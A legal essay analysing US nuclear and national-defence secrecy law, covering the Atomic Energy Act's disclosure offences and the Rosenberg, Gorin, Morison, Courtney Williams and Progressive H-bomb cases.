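Section 2164 lets the president approve exchanges of weapons data with an allied country that has already "made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons", if the exchange is necessary to improve that country's weapons. An official who carries out such an exchange intends to give a foreign nation an advantage. Section 2274 has no exception for authorised disclosures, so the official's protection comes from section 2164.

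Subsection (b) covers people who do not intend harm or foreign advantage but have reason to believe that one or the other will result. It requires more than section 793(d) and (e), under which reason to believe that the information "could be used" to either end is enough. Suppose a scientist publishes an article that reveals how part of a warhead works, with reason to believe that a foreign weapons programme could use it. To convict her under 2274(b), prosecutors must show reason to believe that the data "will be utilized", which would require evidence about likely readers and what they lacked. "Will be utilized" is closer to "is to be used", the test in the Espionage Act's offences of obtaining defence information.

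The gap is wider for documents. On the usual reading of section 793(d) and (e), a person who willfully hands over a defence document can be guilty without proof that he had reason to expect harm. Section 2274(b) requires that proof for both documents and spoken information, and carries the same ten-year maximum prison term. So if the scientist had instead passed a secret warhead drawing to a reporter, an Espionage Act charge would probably be easier to prove, even though Congress wrote the Atomic Energy Act partly because it thought the older law too weak.

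Section 2274 looks less demanding than section 2277 in one respect, because it does not expressly require the defendant to know that the material contains Restricted Data. Section 2277 requires knowledge or reason to believe that it does. The difference would matter most for an outsider, who might have no training or markings to go by. Even so, prosecutors would find it difficult to show that someone intended a foreign nation to benefit from data whose importance he did not understand.

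### Acquiring and tampering

Under section 2275 (*Receipt of Restricted Data*), acquiring Restricted Data is a crime only if the person intends to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation. This offence is harder to prove than its Espionage Act counterpart, section 793(b), which also covers a person who merely has reason to believe the information will be used in either way. The maximum sentence is life under section 2275 and ten years under section 793(b).

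Section 2275 also covers "information", while section 793(b) covers only documents and other physical items. Someone who reads a warhead drawing to describe it to a foreign government has arguably acquired the information as soon as she understands it, even if she copies and removes nothing. An attempt is punishable in the same way, so she could be guilty even if a guard stopped her at the cabinet. But the Act does not define "acquires", and a defendant could argue that it means more than reading.

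A clerk who reads the same drawing out of curiosity does not violate section 2275, even if reading counts as "acquiring". A reporter who obtains it to inform the public does not violate the section either, unless prosecutors can prove an intent to help a foreign nation. Sections 2274 and 2277 do not apply to the clerk because she has communicated nothing. Section 2273, which covers violations that have no criminal penalty of their own, might still apply if she willfully broke certain regulations made under the Act.

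Section 2276 protects the documents themselves from sabotage and removal. It omits "information" from its list of objects, and it covers only items used to produce special nuclear material or for atomic research or development. The United States must conduct or help to fund the work, or the work must use special nuclear material, so a private laboratory that experiments with plutonium can fall within the section. Because the section forbids "removes" and "conceals" as well as destruction, it can apply to an employee who takes papers away, provided that he has the required intent.

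Sections 2274 to 2277 do not make it a separate offence to keep Restricted Data or to lose it through gross negligence. An employee who takes a warhead drawing home to finish some work, with no wish to help anyone abroad, commits no offence under these sections. Prosecutors would look to the retention offences in section 793. Wen Ho Lee, the Mascheronis and the Toebbes, whose cases are discussed later, all faced charges involving Restricted Data.

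The U.S. Code's *Photographing, etc., of Commission installations; penalty* makes it a minor offence for a person on nuclear property to photograph or sketch an installation that the president has designated for protection, unless he gets permission first and promptly submits the picture for inspection. The section also covers unauthorised pictures from aircraft. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a $1,000 fine. Like the Defense Secrets Act of 1911, the section punishes gathering information whatever the person means to do with it.

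### Disclosure by insiders

Section 2277 is the only offence in the table that requires neither intent to harm or help anyone nor reason to expect that result. The government must prove that an insider knowingly passed on Restricted Data, and knew or had reason to believe that the data were restricted and that the recipient was not authorised to receive them. A scientist who tells a reporter a warhead secret to expose a safety problem could be guilty.

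The insiders listed in the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* include present and former members of the armed forces, government employees and contractors, contractors' employees, and companies that hold nuclear licences, together with their staff. The Act defines an "agency of the United States" to include the legislature and the courts, so the list also covers congressional aides and judges' clerks.

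Outsiders do not commit the basic offence. But the section also punishes "whoever conspires to communicate or to receive" Restricted Data, and the repeated "whoever" appears to cover people not on the list. On that reading, a reporter who agrees with a laboratory employee to receive the warhead secret could be guilty if he knows or has reason to believe that the data are restricted and that he is not authorised to have them. A reporter who is sent the secret unexpectedly has not made such an agreement.

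Section 2277 carries only a fine, with a maximum of $2,500 until 1999 and $12,500 now. Congress evidently saw a difference between an insider who talks too freely and one who helps a foreign power. A defendant benefits from this distinction only if prosecutors charge section 2277, because the same disclosure may also violate section 793(d), which carries up to ten years in prison.

### Stopping a disclosure in advance

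Under section 2280, if the nuclear authorities judge that someone has violated the Atomic Energy Act or is about to, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction, an order that forbids the conduct. The Espionage Act gives the government no such power. The authorities must show the court that the person "has engaged or is about to engage" in the violation, but no one has to be convicted first. A person who disobeys the order can be punished for contempt of court.

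The power extends to every provision of the Act and every regulation or order under it. The rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear facilities, reflect the difference between the two kinds of secret. NRC's *Violations* provides for injunctions against breaches of the Atomic Energy Act, but for other classified information it refers only to the requirements and sanctions in Obama's executive order.

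An injunction is most useful to the government before publication, because a later prosecution could not restore the secret. Under the born-secret reading, officials can seek one against a manuscript they have never classified and do not own, on the ground that it contains Restricted Data and that publishing it would violate section 2274(b). They must still satisfy the "will be utilized" test, and an order against a publisher raises a First Amendment objection that section 2280 does not address.

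### Rosenberg and the overlap with the Espionage Act

Many nuclear secrets also relate to the national defence, so the same conduct can violate both statutes. The question of which penalty then applies reached the Supreme Court in June 1953 in the case of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, shortly before their execution.

The government charged the Rosenbergs under the Espionage Act with conspiring in wartime to pass atomic and other military secrets to the Soviet Union. A jury convicted them, and in April 1951 the judge sentenced them to death. The Espionage Act left that choice to the judge. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 allowed a death sentence only if the jury recommended it and found an intent to injure the United States, and the Rosenbergs' jury had done neither. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Rosenberg et al. v. United States* (1953) addressed the argument that the Atomic Energy Act's newer, narrower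 rule had displaced the Espionage Act's.

Lawyers for Edelman, a stranger who called himself the Rosenbergs' "next friend", took the argument to Justice William Douglas after the Court had finished its term. The couple's own lawyers had declined to use it when others suggested it two months earlier. On 17 June Douglas postponed the executions, writing that he had "serious doubts" about a death sentence that no jury had recommended. The Rosenbergs' lawyers then adopted the argument. The government asked the full Court to return. The Court heard argument on 18 June and cancelled the postponement by six votes to three at about noon the next day. The Rosenbergs died in the electric chair that evening.

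Justice Tom Clark gave the fullest reasons for the majority. The U.S. Supreme Court had already held that when two statutes cover the same conduct but require different proof, the government may choose between them. Judges should not find that a later law has silently repealed an earlier one unless Congress's intention is "clear and manifest". If the 1946 Act had displaced the Espionage Act for atomic secrets, Clark wrote, prosecutors would have to split a conspiracy to pass both atomic and non-atomic secrets into two cases. A clause in the 1946 Act also provided that its information section "shall not exclude the applicable provisions of any other laws", which Clark read as an unmistakable reference to the Espionage Act.

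Clark added that the government could not have used the 1946 Act because the atomic spying took place in 1944 and 1945, and the Constitution forbids Congress to punish acts committed before it made them criminal. Justice Robert Jackson made the same point in a separate opinion. He also wrote that the Court was not endorsing the wisdom of the death sentences.

The dissenters answered that the prosecutors had charged one continuous conspiracy, from June 1944 to June 1950, and that nearly four of those years fell after the 1946 Act. Justice Hugo Black thought a court should apply the less harsh statute to a conspiracy that continued under both. He also doubted that the full Court had the power to cancel a single justice's temporary order.

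Justice Felix Frankfurter, who wrote the more detailed dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court, objected to letting prosecutors choose which Act to use. If Congress had made a death sentence depend on the jury, he argued, the government could not escape that condition by charging the crime under the older Act. He did not think this required finding that Congress had repealed the Espionage Act. Frankfurter thought an article by a lawyer for the Senate committee that drafted the 1946 Act seemed to favour applying only the newer Act in a case like this. But he gave no firm answer, and complained that the Court had had less than twelve waking hours to study the legislative history.

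The clause on other laws was the majority's best argument, because it showed that Congress expected the statutes to operate together. The argument from dates was weaker. Clark acknowledged that some of the conspirators' acts took place as late as 1950, though he described them as mainly efforts to avoid detection, and the government had chosen to charge a conspiracy that lasted until then. The clause does not fully resolve Frankfurter's objection, because it preserves the "applicable" provisions of other laws without explaining which penalty applies when two laws cover the same crime.

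Congress rewrote the Act in 1954, the year after the decision, and kept the rule. Section 2279 now provides, without exception, that the criminal sections "shall not exclude the applicable provisions of any other laws". The U.S. Code's *Applicability of other laws* contains a similar provision for the sections on controlling information, except that no agency may use another law in a way that is inconsistent with those sections. The 1946 Act contained a similar exception, which Clark read, with the help of a Senate report, as preventing other agencies from restricting information again after the nuclear authorities had released it.

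The two Acts also still differ on the death penalty, but the Espionage Act is now the harsher one. In 1953, as Clark noted, the Atomic Energy Act was harsher in one respect because it allowed execution for spying in peacetime. Since 1969 it has not allowed execution, while section 794(a) of the Espionage Act still does for some offences that directly concern nuclear weaponry. Someone who gives a warhead drawing to a foreign government, meaning to help it, faces at most life imprisonment under section 2274(a) but could face death under section 794(a), and under *Rosenberg* the prosecutor may choose which to charge.

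## Gorin (1941) and Morison (1988): selling secrets and leaking them to the press

In the late 1930s Hafis Salich was a civilian investigator at the Navy's intelligence office in San Pedro, California, with free access to its files. He sold the contents of more than fifty reports to Mikhail Gorin, a Soviet citizen gathering information for his government. Most of the reports concerned Japanese officials and private citizens on the west coast whose movements interested the Navy, and some described fishing boats the Navy suspected of spying. A jury convicted both men of obtaining defence documents, delivering them to a foreign agent and conspiring to deliver them. Gorin's longest sentence was six years and Salich's was four.

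The U.S. Supreme Court decided their appeal in *Gorin v. United States* (1941), which is still the leading authority on what the Espionage Act protects. Their lawyers argued that the Act covered only information about the places and things Congress had listed, such as ships, forts and signal stations. If it went further, they said, a jury could decide that an innocuous report on a crop yield was "connected" with the national defence, and nobody could know in advance what the law prohibited.

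Justice Stanley Reed, writing for all eight justices who took part, rejected both points. He adopted the government's definition, under which national defence means the armed forces "and the related activities of national preparedness". The Navy's reports qualified because a foreign government could use them to follow the agents named in them, warn people under surveillance or judge how well the United States caught spies.

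A definition that broad might have made the law too vague to enforce. Reed answered that the prosecution also had to prove intent, or reason to believe, that the information was "to be used" to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation. "This requires those prosecuted to have acted in bad faith," he wrote. He added that a person who passed on a report published by Congress or the military could hardly have intended to give a foreign government an advantage.

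Bad faith in this sense does not require hostility to the United States. In a written statement to the FBI, quoted in the appeals court's opinion in *Gorin v. United States*, Salich insisted that his conduct, "aside from being highly unethical", had not harmed the country. That did not help him, because the Act also covers information meant for the advantage of a foreign nation, friendly or not. Reed observed that the status of a foreign government may change, and before the end of 1941 the Soviet Union and the United States were fighting on the same side.

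The Court also left it to the jury to decide whether a particular document relates to the national defence, after the judge explains what kind of information the law covers. The trial judge had told Gorin's jury that the connection must be "reasonable and direct". Because this question is for the jury, a defendant can rarely persuade a judge to dismiss a case on this ground before the jury has considered it.

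Reed's answer on vagueness works well for people who sell secrets to foreign agents, but less well for people who leak to the press. Leakers are usually charged under subsections (d) and (e) of section 793, which do not contain the words "is to be used", so courts applying them to leaks had to find another way to limit them.

### Public facts and official secrets

*United States v. Heine* (1945) set one limit on the Espionage Act. Edmund Heine, a naturalised American who had worked for Ford, compiled reports on the American aircraft industry for Germany, using magazines, newspapers, technical catalogues and conversations with people in the trade. A jury convicted him of espionage, but the federal appeals court in New York reversed the conviction.

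Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the Act could not cover information about every activity that contributes to defence in wartime, since "in modern war there are none which do not". Steel production, farm yields and engineering schools would all qualify. The subject of the information could therefore no longer determine whether the Act applied, so Hand asked instead whether anyone had kept the information secret. Heine's material was lawfully open to anyone willing to search for it and piece it together, and the armed services had not asked the manufacturers to withhold it.

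The requirement that national defence information be closely held comes from *Heine*. It depends on the information rather than the defendant's state of mind, so it protects even someone who wants to help an enemy, if he works from material the government has allowed to circulate.

Theresa Squillacote, a Pentagon lawyer, tried to extend that protection half a century later. She had given four classified documents to an FBI agent posing as a South African official, and her defence argued that much of their content was already available in public sources. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld her conviction in 2000. Her lawyers reprinted its opinion in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2000) when they asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

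The Fourth Circuit reasoned that the government's own estimate of its strengths and weaknesses has a value that an outsider's similar estimate lacks, because an adversary can learn from it what American officials believe. An official document therefore remains closely held until the official information in it is lawfully available to the public, even if similar facts have appeared elsewhere.

If a trade magazine correctly guesses the detection range of a submarine's sonar, anyone may repeat the guess. The engineer's page on that sonar is still national defence information, because it would confirm the guess. This distinction is sensible for documents, but it makes the closely held requirement easier for prosecutors to satisfy, because a defendant can't show that the government stopped guarding its own figures just by producing press cuttings on the same subject.

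### Morison and the satellite photographs

Samuel Loring Morison worked from 1974 as an analyst at the Naval Intelligence Support Center in Suitland, Maryland, where he had a Top Secret clearance. He also worked part-time for *Jane's Fighting Ships*, a British reference annual. The Navy allowed this on condition that he supplied no classified information. By 1984 he was unhappy at the Navy and hoped for a full-time job at *Jane's*, which had just started a weekly magazine. The magazine's editor, Derek Wood, met him in Washington that June and asked for details of an explosion at a Soviet naval base.

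According to the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Morison* (1988), Morison sent Wood about three typed pages on the explosion. Then, on 24 July, he noticed photographs on a colleague's desk. An American KH-11 spy satellite had taken them, and they showed a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction on the Black Sea. Morison took them when nobody was looking, cut off the borders with the "Secret" stamp and a warning about intelligence sources, and posted them to Wood. *Jane's Defence Weekly* published them within days and passed them to other news organisations. *The Washington Post* printed one on 8 August.

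Morison told investigators that he had never seen the photographs and suggested they question two colleagues instead. Investigators found his letters to *Jane's* on his office typewriter ribbon and his fingerprint on one of the returned photographs. At his home they found parts of two secret intelligence reports on the explosion, in an envelope marked for Wood.

Prosecutors charged Morison under section 793(d) for sending the photographs and under 793(e) for keeping the reports. They added two counts of stealing government property. The jury convicted him on all four counts, which carried a combined maximum of 40 years, and the judge sentenced him to two years.

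### The court's reasons for applying the Act to leaks

Morison did not deny that the wording of section 793 covered him. He argued that Congress had meant to punish only classic spying for a foreign government, whereas he had sent his material to a magazine.

Judge Donald Russell, who wrote the Fourth Circuit's main opinion, began with the text. Both subsections apply to "whoever" passes defence material to a person not entitled to receive it, and neither contains an exception for the press. He thought this settled the matter, but he also considered the structure of the Act. Section 794 already covered delivery to foreign agents and carried much heavier penalties. He reasoned that Congress would have had little reason to write two offences if section 793(d) also covered only spies.

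Russell thought the legislative history also supported this reading. Senator Lee Overman, who managed the 1917 bill, had explained that a recipient was not "entitled" if a statute or "any rule or regulation prescribed" forbade the disclosure. Russell also used this explanation to answer a vagueness objection, reasoning that the classification rules show who is entitled to a document and that Morison knew *Jane's* had no clearance.

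Edgar and Schmidt had argued that Congress undermined this reading in 1917 when it removed President Wilson's power to control what newspapers printed about defence. Without that power, they said, no rule made anyone "not entitled". Russell replied that the 1911 act had used almost the same phrase without any such provision. His point is sound, but it does not show that the Congress of 1917 expected anyone to use the phrase against a newspaper's source.

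Morison's lawyers also argued that the government had rarely used the law this way in seventy years. It had previously brought only one case against a non-spy solely under these subsections, over the leak of the Pentagon Papers, and a judge had dismissed it in 1973 for prosecutorial misconduct. Russell did not accept that rare use made the law void. He attributed the small number of prosecutions to the difficulty of proving these crimes and the risk of revealing more secrets at trial.

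Russell rejected the First Amendment defence. He saw no right to freedom of speech or the press at stake when an intelligence employee stole secret files, and wrote that accepting the defence would turn the amendment into "a warrant for thievery". He relied mainly on *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), in which the Supreme Court required reporters to testify before grand juries and remarked that neither a reporter nor a source may steal documents with impunity. He also cited *Marchetti* and *Snepp*, civil cases that enforced secrecy agreements signed by CIA employees, but conceded that neither was directly on point. None of the three cases decided whether Congress may imprison an official for telling the press something true about the government.

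### What the jury had to find

The conviction survived largely because of how the trial judge, Joseph Young, had explained the law to the jury. He defined national defence much as the Court had in *Gorin*, then required prosecutors to prove two more things about the photographs and reports:

- their disclosure could damage the United States or help an enemy;
- the government had closely held them, so that they were not available to the general public.

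Under the jury instructions, Morison acted "willfully" only if he acted deliberately and "with the specific intent to do something that the law forbids". He did not act willfully if he was careless or honestly believed that the Navy had approved the release. The Fourth Circuit had approved similar instructions in a 1980 spying case, *United States v. Truong Dinh Hung*.

These requirements partly replace the intent element that the Court relied on to uphold the Act in *Gorin*. They are weaker because potential damage depends on the document rather than on what the defendant expected to happen to it. A jury can find that a photograph might help an enemy even if the person who leaked it believed that it could not. On the usual reading of section 793, prosecutors in cases involving documents need not show that the defendant had reason to believe that it could.

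The Washington Post's *Morison Convicted of Spying Stealing Navy Documents* describes Morison's trial as coming down to whether the satellite's abilities were still closely held after earlier leaks, and whether one more disclosure could do any harm. Defence witnesses made a reasonable case that it could not, since the Soviets knew what their own ship looked like and had already obtained a copy of the satellite's technical manual. The government's witnesses disagreed, and the jury believed them.

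Some of the judge's rulings on evidence made the defence harder. Two reporters were willing to testify that another official had leaked some of the same information, but would not name the official. Young ruled that if they testified, prosecutors could ask for the name, and the appeals court agreed. The ruling is fair to the government, which could not otherwise test the claim, but it means that a defendant who wants to prove earlier leaks may need journalists to expose their sources.

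### Two judges' doubts

All three appeals judges voted to uphold the conviction, but two of them did not share Russell's view that the First Amendment was irrelevant.

Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson agreed with Russell's reading of the statute and wrote separately about the press. "National security is public security, not government security from informed criticism," he wrote. He accepted that the photographs had added to public understanding of Soviet naval power, and that voters cannot hold officials to account over secrets they do not know exist.

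He nonetheless thought that judges should defer to Congress and the executive. To weigh a leak's value against its harm, judges would have to understand the most advanced surveillance systems and predict the effects of exposing them, and he observed that they know less about satellites than about legal tools such as subpoenas. He also argued that if the courts reversed Morison's conviction because it might discourage sources, any employee with access to secrets could undo a programme that elected officials had approved.

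Wilkinson thought Young's instructions would protect officials who revealed waste or misconduct where the disclosure threatened only embarrassment. He also predicted that a "political firestorm" would make prosecutions of such officials rare. He stressed that the case did not decide whether the Act could apply to the press for receiving or publishing secrets. The later prosecution of two lobbyists, Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, tested the Act's use against recipients.

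Judge James Dickson Phillips joined Wilkinson's opinion but was less comfortable with the result. He called the Espionage Act's provisions "unwieldy and imprecise instruments" for prosecuting people who leak to the press. He thought the phrase "relating to the national defense" would be unconstitutionally vague and broad without the instruction on potential damage. He had doubts even with the instruction, because almost any defence information has some potential to cause damage. He might have rejected the wording if earlier decisions had not already approved it.

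Phillips also insisted that a "Secret" stamp cannot by itself prove that releasing a document could do harm. Otherwise, he warned, judges would have created the general secrets law that Congress had refused to pass. He called case-by-case jury instructions "a slender reed" on which to rest the Act's constitutionality. He hoped Congress would write a better law, but it has not done so.

### Why a good motive is no defence

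When the FBI questioned Morison, an officer suggested that he might have wanted to publicise the Soviet build-up so that the Navy would get more money. Morison, in Russell's words, "seemed to jump at this suggestion". But the evidence pointed to personal gain. Wood authorised a $300 payment to him shortly after *Jane's* published the photographs, and Morison wanted a job there.

The result would probably have been the same if Morison's motives had been entirely public-spirited. In a ruling before the trial, Judge Young had written that "the most laudable motives, or any motive at all" were irrelevant under the statute. When Morison's lawyers attacked that statement on appeal, Russell answered that the jury had never heard it and that the instruction on "willfully" was correct, so the Fourth Circuit did not formally adopt Young's sentence. But under that instruction, the jury had to decide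 only whether Morison knowingly broke the law, not why he did so. The instruction did mention a "bad purpose", but Young defined this as a purpose "either to disobey or to disregard the law".

An employee who knows that a release is forbidden therefore acts willfully even if she thinks the public has a right to the information.

Young also excluded most evidence of Morison's character. The managing director of *Jane's* had agreed that Morison was a patriot "of the first rank", but then conceded that a man who knowingly sent out unauthorised photographs was not acting in his country's interest. Young struck out all of this testimony. The appeals court thought that this had probably helped the defence.

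The best justification for this rule comes from Wilkinson's question of "who, finally, must decide". A public-interest defence would let each employee judge first whether a secret deserved protection, and a jury judge again after the secret was out. Neither would know everything the secret protected. But the officials who classify a document sometimes have a personal interest in hiding its contents. The law gives the public no say in that decision, and an employee who finds serious wrongdoing may be able to complain only to those same officials. Wilkinson acknowledged most of this difficulty but thought the alternative was worse.

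Congress could create a public-interest defence by statute. In March 2026, Representative Rashida Tlaib introduced a bill to restrict use of the Espionage Act against whistleblowers and journalists, named after the Pentagon Papers leaker Daniel Ellsberg. For now, a good motive can affect a defendant's case only indirectly, through a prosecutor's decision to charge, a judge's sentence or a president's clemency. President Bill Clinton pardoned Morison in 2001.

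### Leakers and spies

Critics have long complained that these cases treat people who inform the public as if they had spied for an enemy. Multinational Monitor's *Corporate Secrecy v. The Right* (1986) made this complaint soon after Morison's trial. The Justice Department had argued that publishing the photographs showed the Soviet Union what American satellites could do, and so was equivalent to handing it the information. Judge Young of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland accepted this argument when he refused to dismiss the charges in *United States v. Morison* (1985). As Multinational Monitor quoted him, the danger "is just as great when this information is leaked to the press".

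The government is right that foreign intelligence services read newspapers. A published secret can reach every hostile country at once, while a spy usually serves one. But the Navy knew its photographs were missing as soon as it saw them in print, and could start to adapt. It might have learned of a secret sale years later or not at all. Young also compared only the effects of disclosure, while criminal law normally considers blame as well. A man who wants to inform his fellow citizens is less to blame than one who wants to arm an enemy, even if they do equal damage.

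The Act does recognise that difference to some extent, and critics tend to understate this. Section 794 punishes delivery to a foreign government far more severely than section 793 punishes a leak. But under section 793, a clerk who sells documents to a defence company faces the same charge and maximum sentence as one who gives them to a reporter to expose a crime, and people commonly say both violated an "espionage" law.

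The critics' stronger argument is that the other safeguards are weak. Potential damage is easy to allege, as Phillips saw, and jurors have little basis for contradicting an intelligence officer who testifies to it. Later prosecutions also undercut Wilkinson's prediction about political restraint. From 2009 onwards, prosecutors charged the press's sources far more often than before. One of those sources was Chelsea Manning, who gave military and diplomatic files to the website WikiLeaks.

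### Courtney Williams and Delta Force

Courtney Williams, an Army veteran, worked from 2010 to 2016 for a secret unit at Fort Bragg in North Carolina. Court papers do not name the unit, but the journalist Seth Harp identified it as Delta Force, the Army's elite commando unit. She held a Top Secret clearance and helped maintain the false identities that its members used on missions.

According to Harp's reporting, retold in The Dissenter's *DOJ Targets Fort Bragg Whistleblower With Espionage Act Prosecution*, she said a commander sexually harassed and humiliated her. She complained within the unit, to an inspector general and finally to the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination. She said her superiors retaliated with a poor performance review and eventually took away her clearance. In its papers, the government says only that the unit suspended her access after an internal investigation.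 According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Army veteran charged under Espionage Act for sharing classified details* (2026), she reached a settlement and retired in 2018. Harp told her story in a magazine article and in his book *The Fort Bragg Cartel*, both published on 12 August 2025.

Prosecutors filed a complaint against her on 3 April 2026. The FBI arrested her on 7 April, and a grand jury indicted her the next day on four counts under section 793(d), which carry a combined maximum sentence of 40 years. According to the Star-Telegram's *Ex-Fort Bragg employee accused of leaking Army secrets*, the indictment alleges that she revealed the unit's covert methods, the names of people assigned to it and a cover identity. The Justice Department's *Former Army Employee and Top Secret Clearance Holder Arrested and Charged* adds that she disclosed some defence information through her own social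 media accounts. The charges do not concern the harassment allegations.

In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Fox (2026) described more than ten hours of telephone calls between Williams and the journalist, about 180 text messages, and computer files with names such as "Batch 1 for Reporter". The nondisclosure agreement that Williams signed in 2010 warned her about section 793. After publication, an official with authority to classify the unit's information reviewed the article and the book and found Secret material in both, much of it attributed to Williams by name.

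Williams's messages are the most damaging evidence. On publication day she wrote to Harp that she was concerned about "the amount of classified information being disclosed". She told her mother that she might be arrested for it, and when her mother asked how she knew, she replied that the unit had told its staff "100 times a day". She cited section 798, which covers codes and communications intelligence, but she is not charged under it. The mistake is unlikely to help her, since willfulness requires knowing that the conduct is unlawful but not which section prohibits it.

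The same messages could also help Williams's defence. She told Harp that she had expected some of what she said to remain background, to help him understand how the unit worked. That expectation alone does not defeat the charge, because section 793(d) punishes communication to anyone not entitled to receive the information, including a reporter without a clearance, whether or not he publishes it. But she wrote the messages after seeing the material in print, so her lawyers could argue that they show what she realised in August 2025 rather than what she knew during the calls, which began in January 2022.

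Harp disputes parts of the government's case. He wrote that everything Williams gave him for the book was on the record, which is hard to reconcile with her message. Fox inferred that a storage drive Williams had sent Harp probably held classified material. Harp replied that it held a public discrimination complaint too large to email. Breed and Robertson, of the Associated Press, report that he also said former Delta Force operators disclose such information on podcasts.

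The podcast argument concerns whether the information was closely held. On that question, federal courts in North Carolina must follow *Morison* and *Squillacote* because the state lies within the Fourth Circuit. If the government had let the unit's methods become public, *Heine* would help Williams. But if veterans talked without permission, prosecutors can answer under *Squillacote* that unofficial talk does not make the Army's own information lawfully available. The defence would need to show that the Army had approved the disclosures, or that they covered the same details and the Army had made no effort to guard those details.

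The case against Williams is harder to prove than the case against Morison in two respects. Morison cut the warnings off photographs, whereas the evidence against Williams centres on conversations, which had no such markings. Because the charge concerns spoken information, prosecutors must also prove that she had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Her training and daily work with cover identities are better evidence of what she understood when she spoke than a classification review carried out after publication, which shows what officials think of the information now.

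Williams's employment history may also lead to a dispute over which subsection applies. Section 793(d) covers people who hold defence information lawfully, and she had left the unit more than five years before the first call. Fox treats her as a lawful possessor because she learned the information in her job. If a court disagreed, prosecutors could use subsection (e), which has the same maximum sentence.

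The Freedom of the Press Foundation (2026) objects that the complaint is vague about what Williams revealed and what danger it caused. Fox's affidavit describes the danger in general terms: an enemy that knows a unit's methods can defend against them, and soldiers may die or be imprisoned by a hostile country. A more detailed public document might repeat the disclosure. At trial, however, a general description will not be enough, because *Morison* requires the jury to find that the particular information was potentially damaging.

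On 13 April a magistrate judge released Williams to home detention with electronic monitoring and barred her from speaking to reporters or using social media. Such releases are unusual in Espionage Act cases, according to *CIA Contractor Facing Espionage Act Charge Is Out On Bail* (Gosztola, 2026), an article about Ian Brinksman, another alleged press source. At the end of November 2026, the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker still listed Williams as awaiting trial at home, with no plea or verdict.

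## The Progressive (1979): nuclear weapons information assembled from public sources

Howard Morland, a freelance writer on energy and nuclear weapons, had no clearance, unlike Morison and Williams, who held clearances for the jobs in which they learned the government's secrets. He interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees, and by early 1979 he believed he had worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates. The Harvard Crimson pointed out in an editorial that April that he had seen no classified material and that his scientific training consisted of a few college courses. Under the born-secret reading of the Atomic Energy Act, what he wrote could still be Restricted Data.

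Morland was writing for *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin. He said he wanted ordinary citizens to have informed opinions about nuclear weapons. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that secrecy did not keep the country safe.

According to Quist, the resulting lawsuit is the only one the government has brought over Restricted Data against a private party who refused to comply. Others had complied with earlier requests. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb that the physicist Hans Bethe had written for *Scientific American*. The magazine cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s, at the commission's request, four companies gave up private research on enriching uranium in centrifuges.

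### From the draft to the injunction

*United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), the opinion of the judge who heard the case, gives the fullest account of the dispute. On 27 February 1979 the managing editor, Samuel Day, sent Morland's draft to the Energy Department to have the technical details verified. Two senior officials concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data at the Secret level. On 1 March the department's chief lawyer telephoned Day and Knoll, told them that publication would injure the United States and help other nations, and asked them not to go ahead. The next day an assistant secretary offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the magazine could print the rest.

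The magazine refused, and its lawyer told the department on 7 March that it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a court order. The government sued the following day under section 2280, the Atomic Energy Act's injunction power. It argued that publication would violate section 2274(b), which forbids communicating Restricted Data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage.

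Judge Robert Warren in Milwaukee took the case after a judge in Madison withdrew. On 9 March he temporarily barred disclosure of any Restricted Data in the article, and he later extended the order so that both sides could file more evidence. The order also restricted what the editors could say about the case. Knoll told the radio broadcaster MPR (1979) that he could not confirm or deny other published material because doing so might give a clue to the article's contents. By then the *Milwaukee Sentinel* had sent a reporter into public libraries, and Knoll could not comment on that either.

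At the hearing on 26 March, Warren said he was prepared to grant a preliminary injunction, which would last until a full trial, but he offered the parties mediation as a way to avoid it. A panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge would spend ten days trying to mediate over the disputed passages. The Federation of American Scientists, which feared that the case would damage both press freedom and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, had suggested a settlement.

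The magazine declined, and its lawyer said the editors would not compromise their First Amendment rights, according to *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Warren said he was disappointed because he had hoped to avoid setting what might be "a dangerous precedent". He issued the injunction that day and signed his detailed findings on 28 March.

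### How public facts could form a secret

The magazine argued that any diligent researcher could find the article's information, and that other countries already had it or could get it. The government replied that the article also contained a core of information nobody had published. It added that even if the information had been published, a court should compare the practical effect of the earlier disclosures with that of the new one, because the danger came from explaining certain concepts together for the first time.

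Warren accepted both replies. He found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb's operation that he did not see in public sources. Bethe, whose own article the commission had censored in 1950, stated as a government witness that the public literature did not reveal the manuscript's design and operational concepts, and that he did not believe scientists outside the government weapons programmes knew them. Warren also found that published sources suggested several possible designs but that none correctly described the type the United States used.

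Warren first considered the skill needed to combine public information. To write the article, Morland had to recognise which facts were relevant, ask the right questions and fill gaps in the sources with correct guesses. Warren compared him with the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Few of the people who could see the photograph could have done the same. Warren also cited French physicists who, in the late 1930s, left an essential part of the chain reaction out of an equation. No physicist noticed the omission for about a year, though the missing idea later seemed elementary.

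Warren therefore reasoned that a correct account assembled partly from public facts could give a foreign government information that the scattered facts did not, and could save it from pursuing designs that would never work.

This is a fair description of how people make discoveries, but a less satisfactory legal test, because it treats a writer's insight as a reason to suppress the work. Judge Learned Hand had taken nearly the opposite view of the Espionage Act in *Heine*, where the defendant had also pieced together material that was open to anyone. Warren did not discuss *Heine*, and the two statutes differ. Courts require national defence information to be closely held, but the definition of Restricted Data has no such requirement, so on its wording a fact that officials have not released can be available in public libraries and still be Restricted Data.

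Warren found that some of the concepts did not appear in public sources, so he did not decide whether an article made up entirely of published facts would be Restricted Data.

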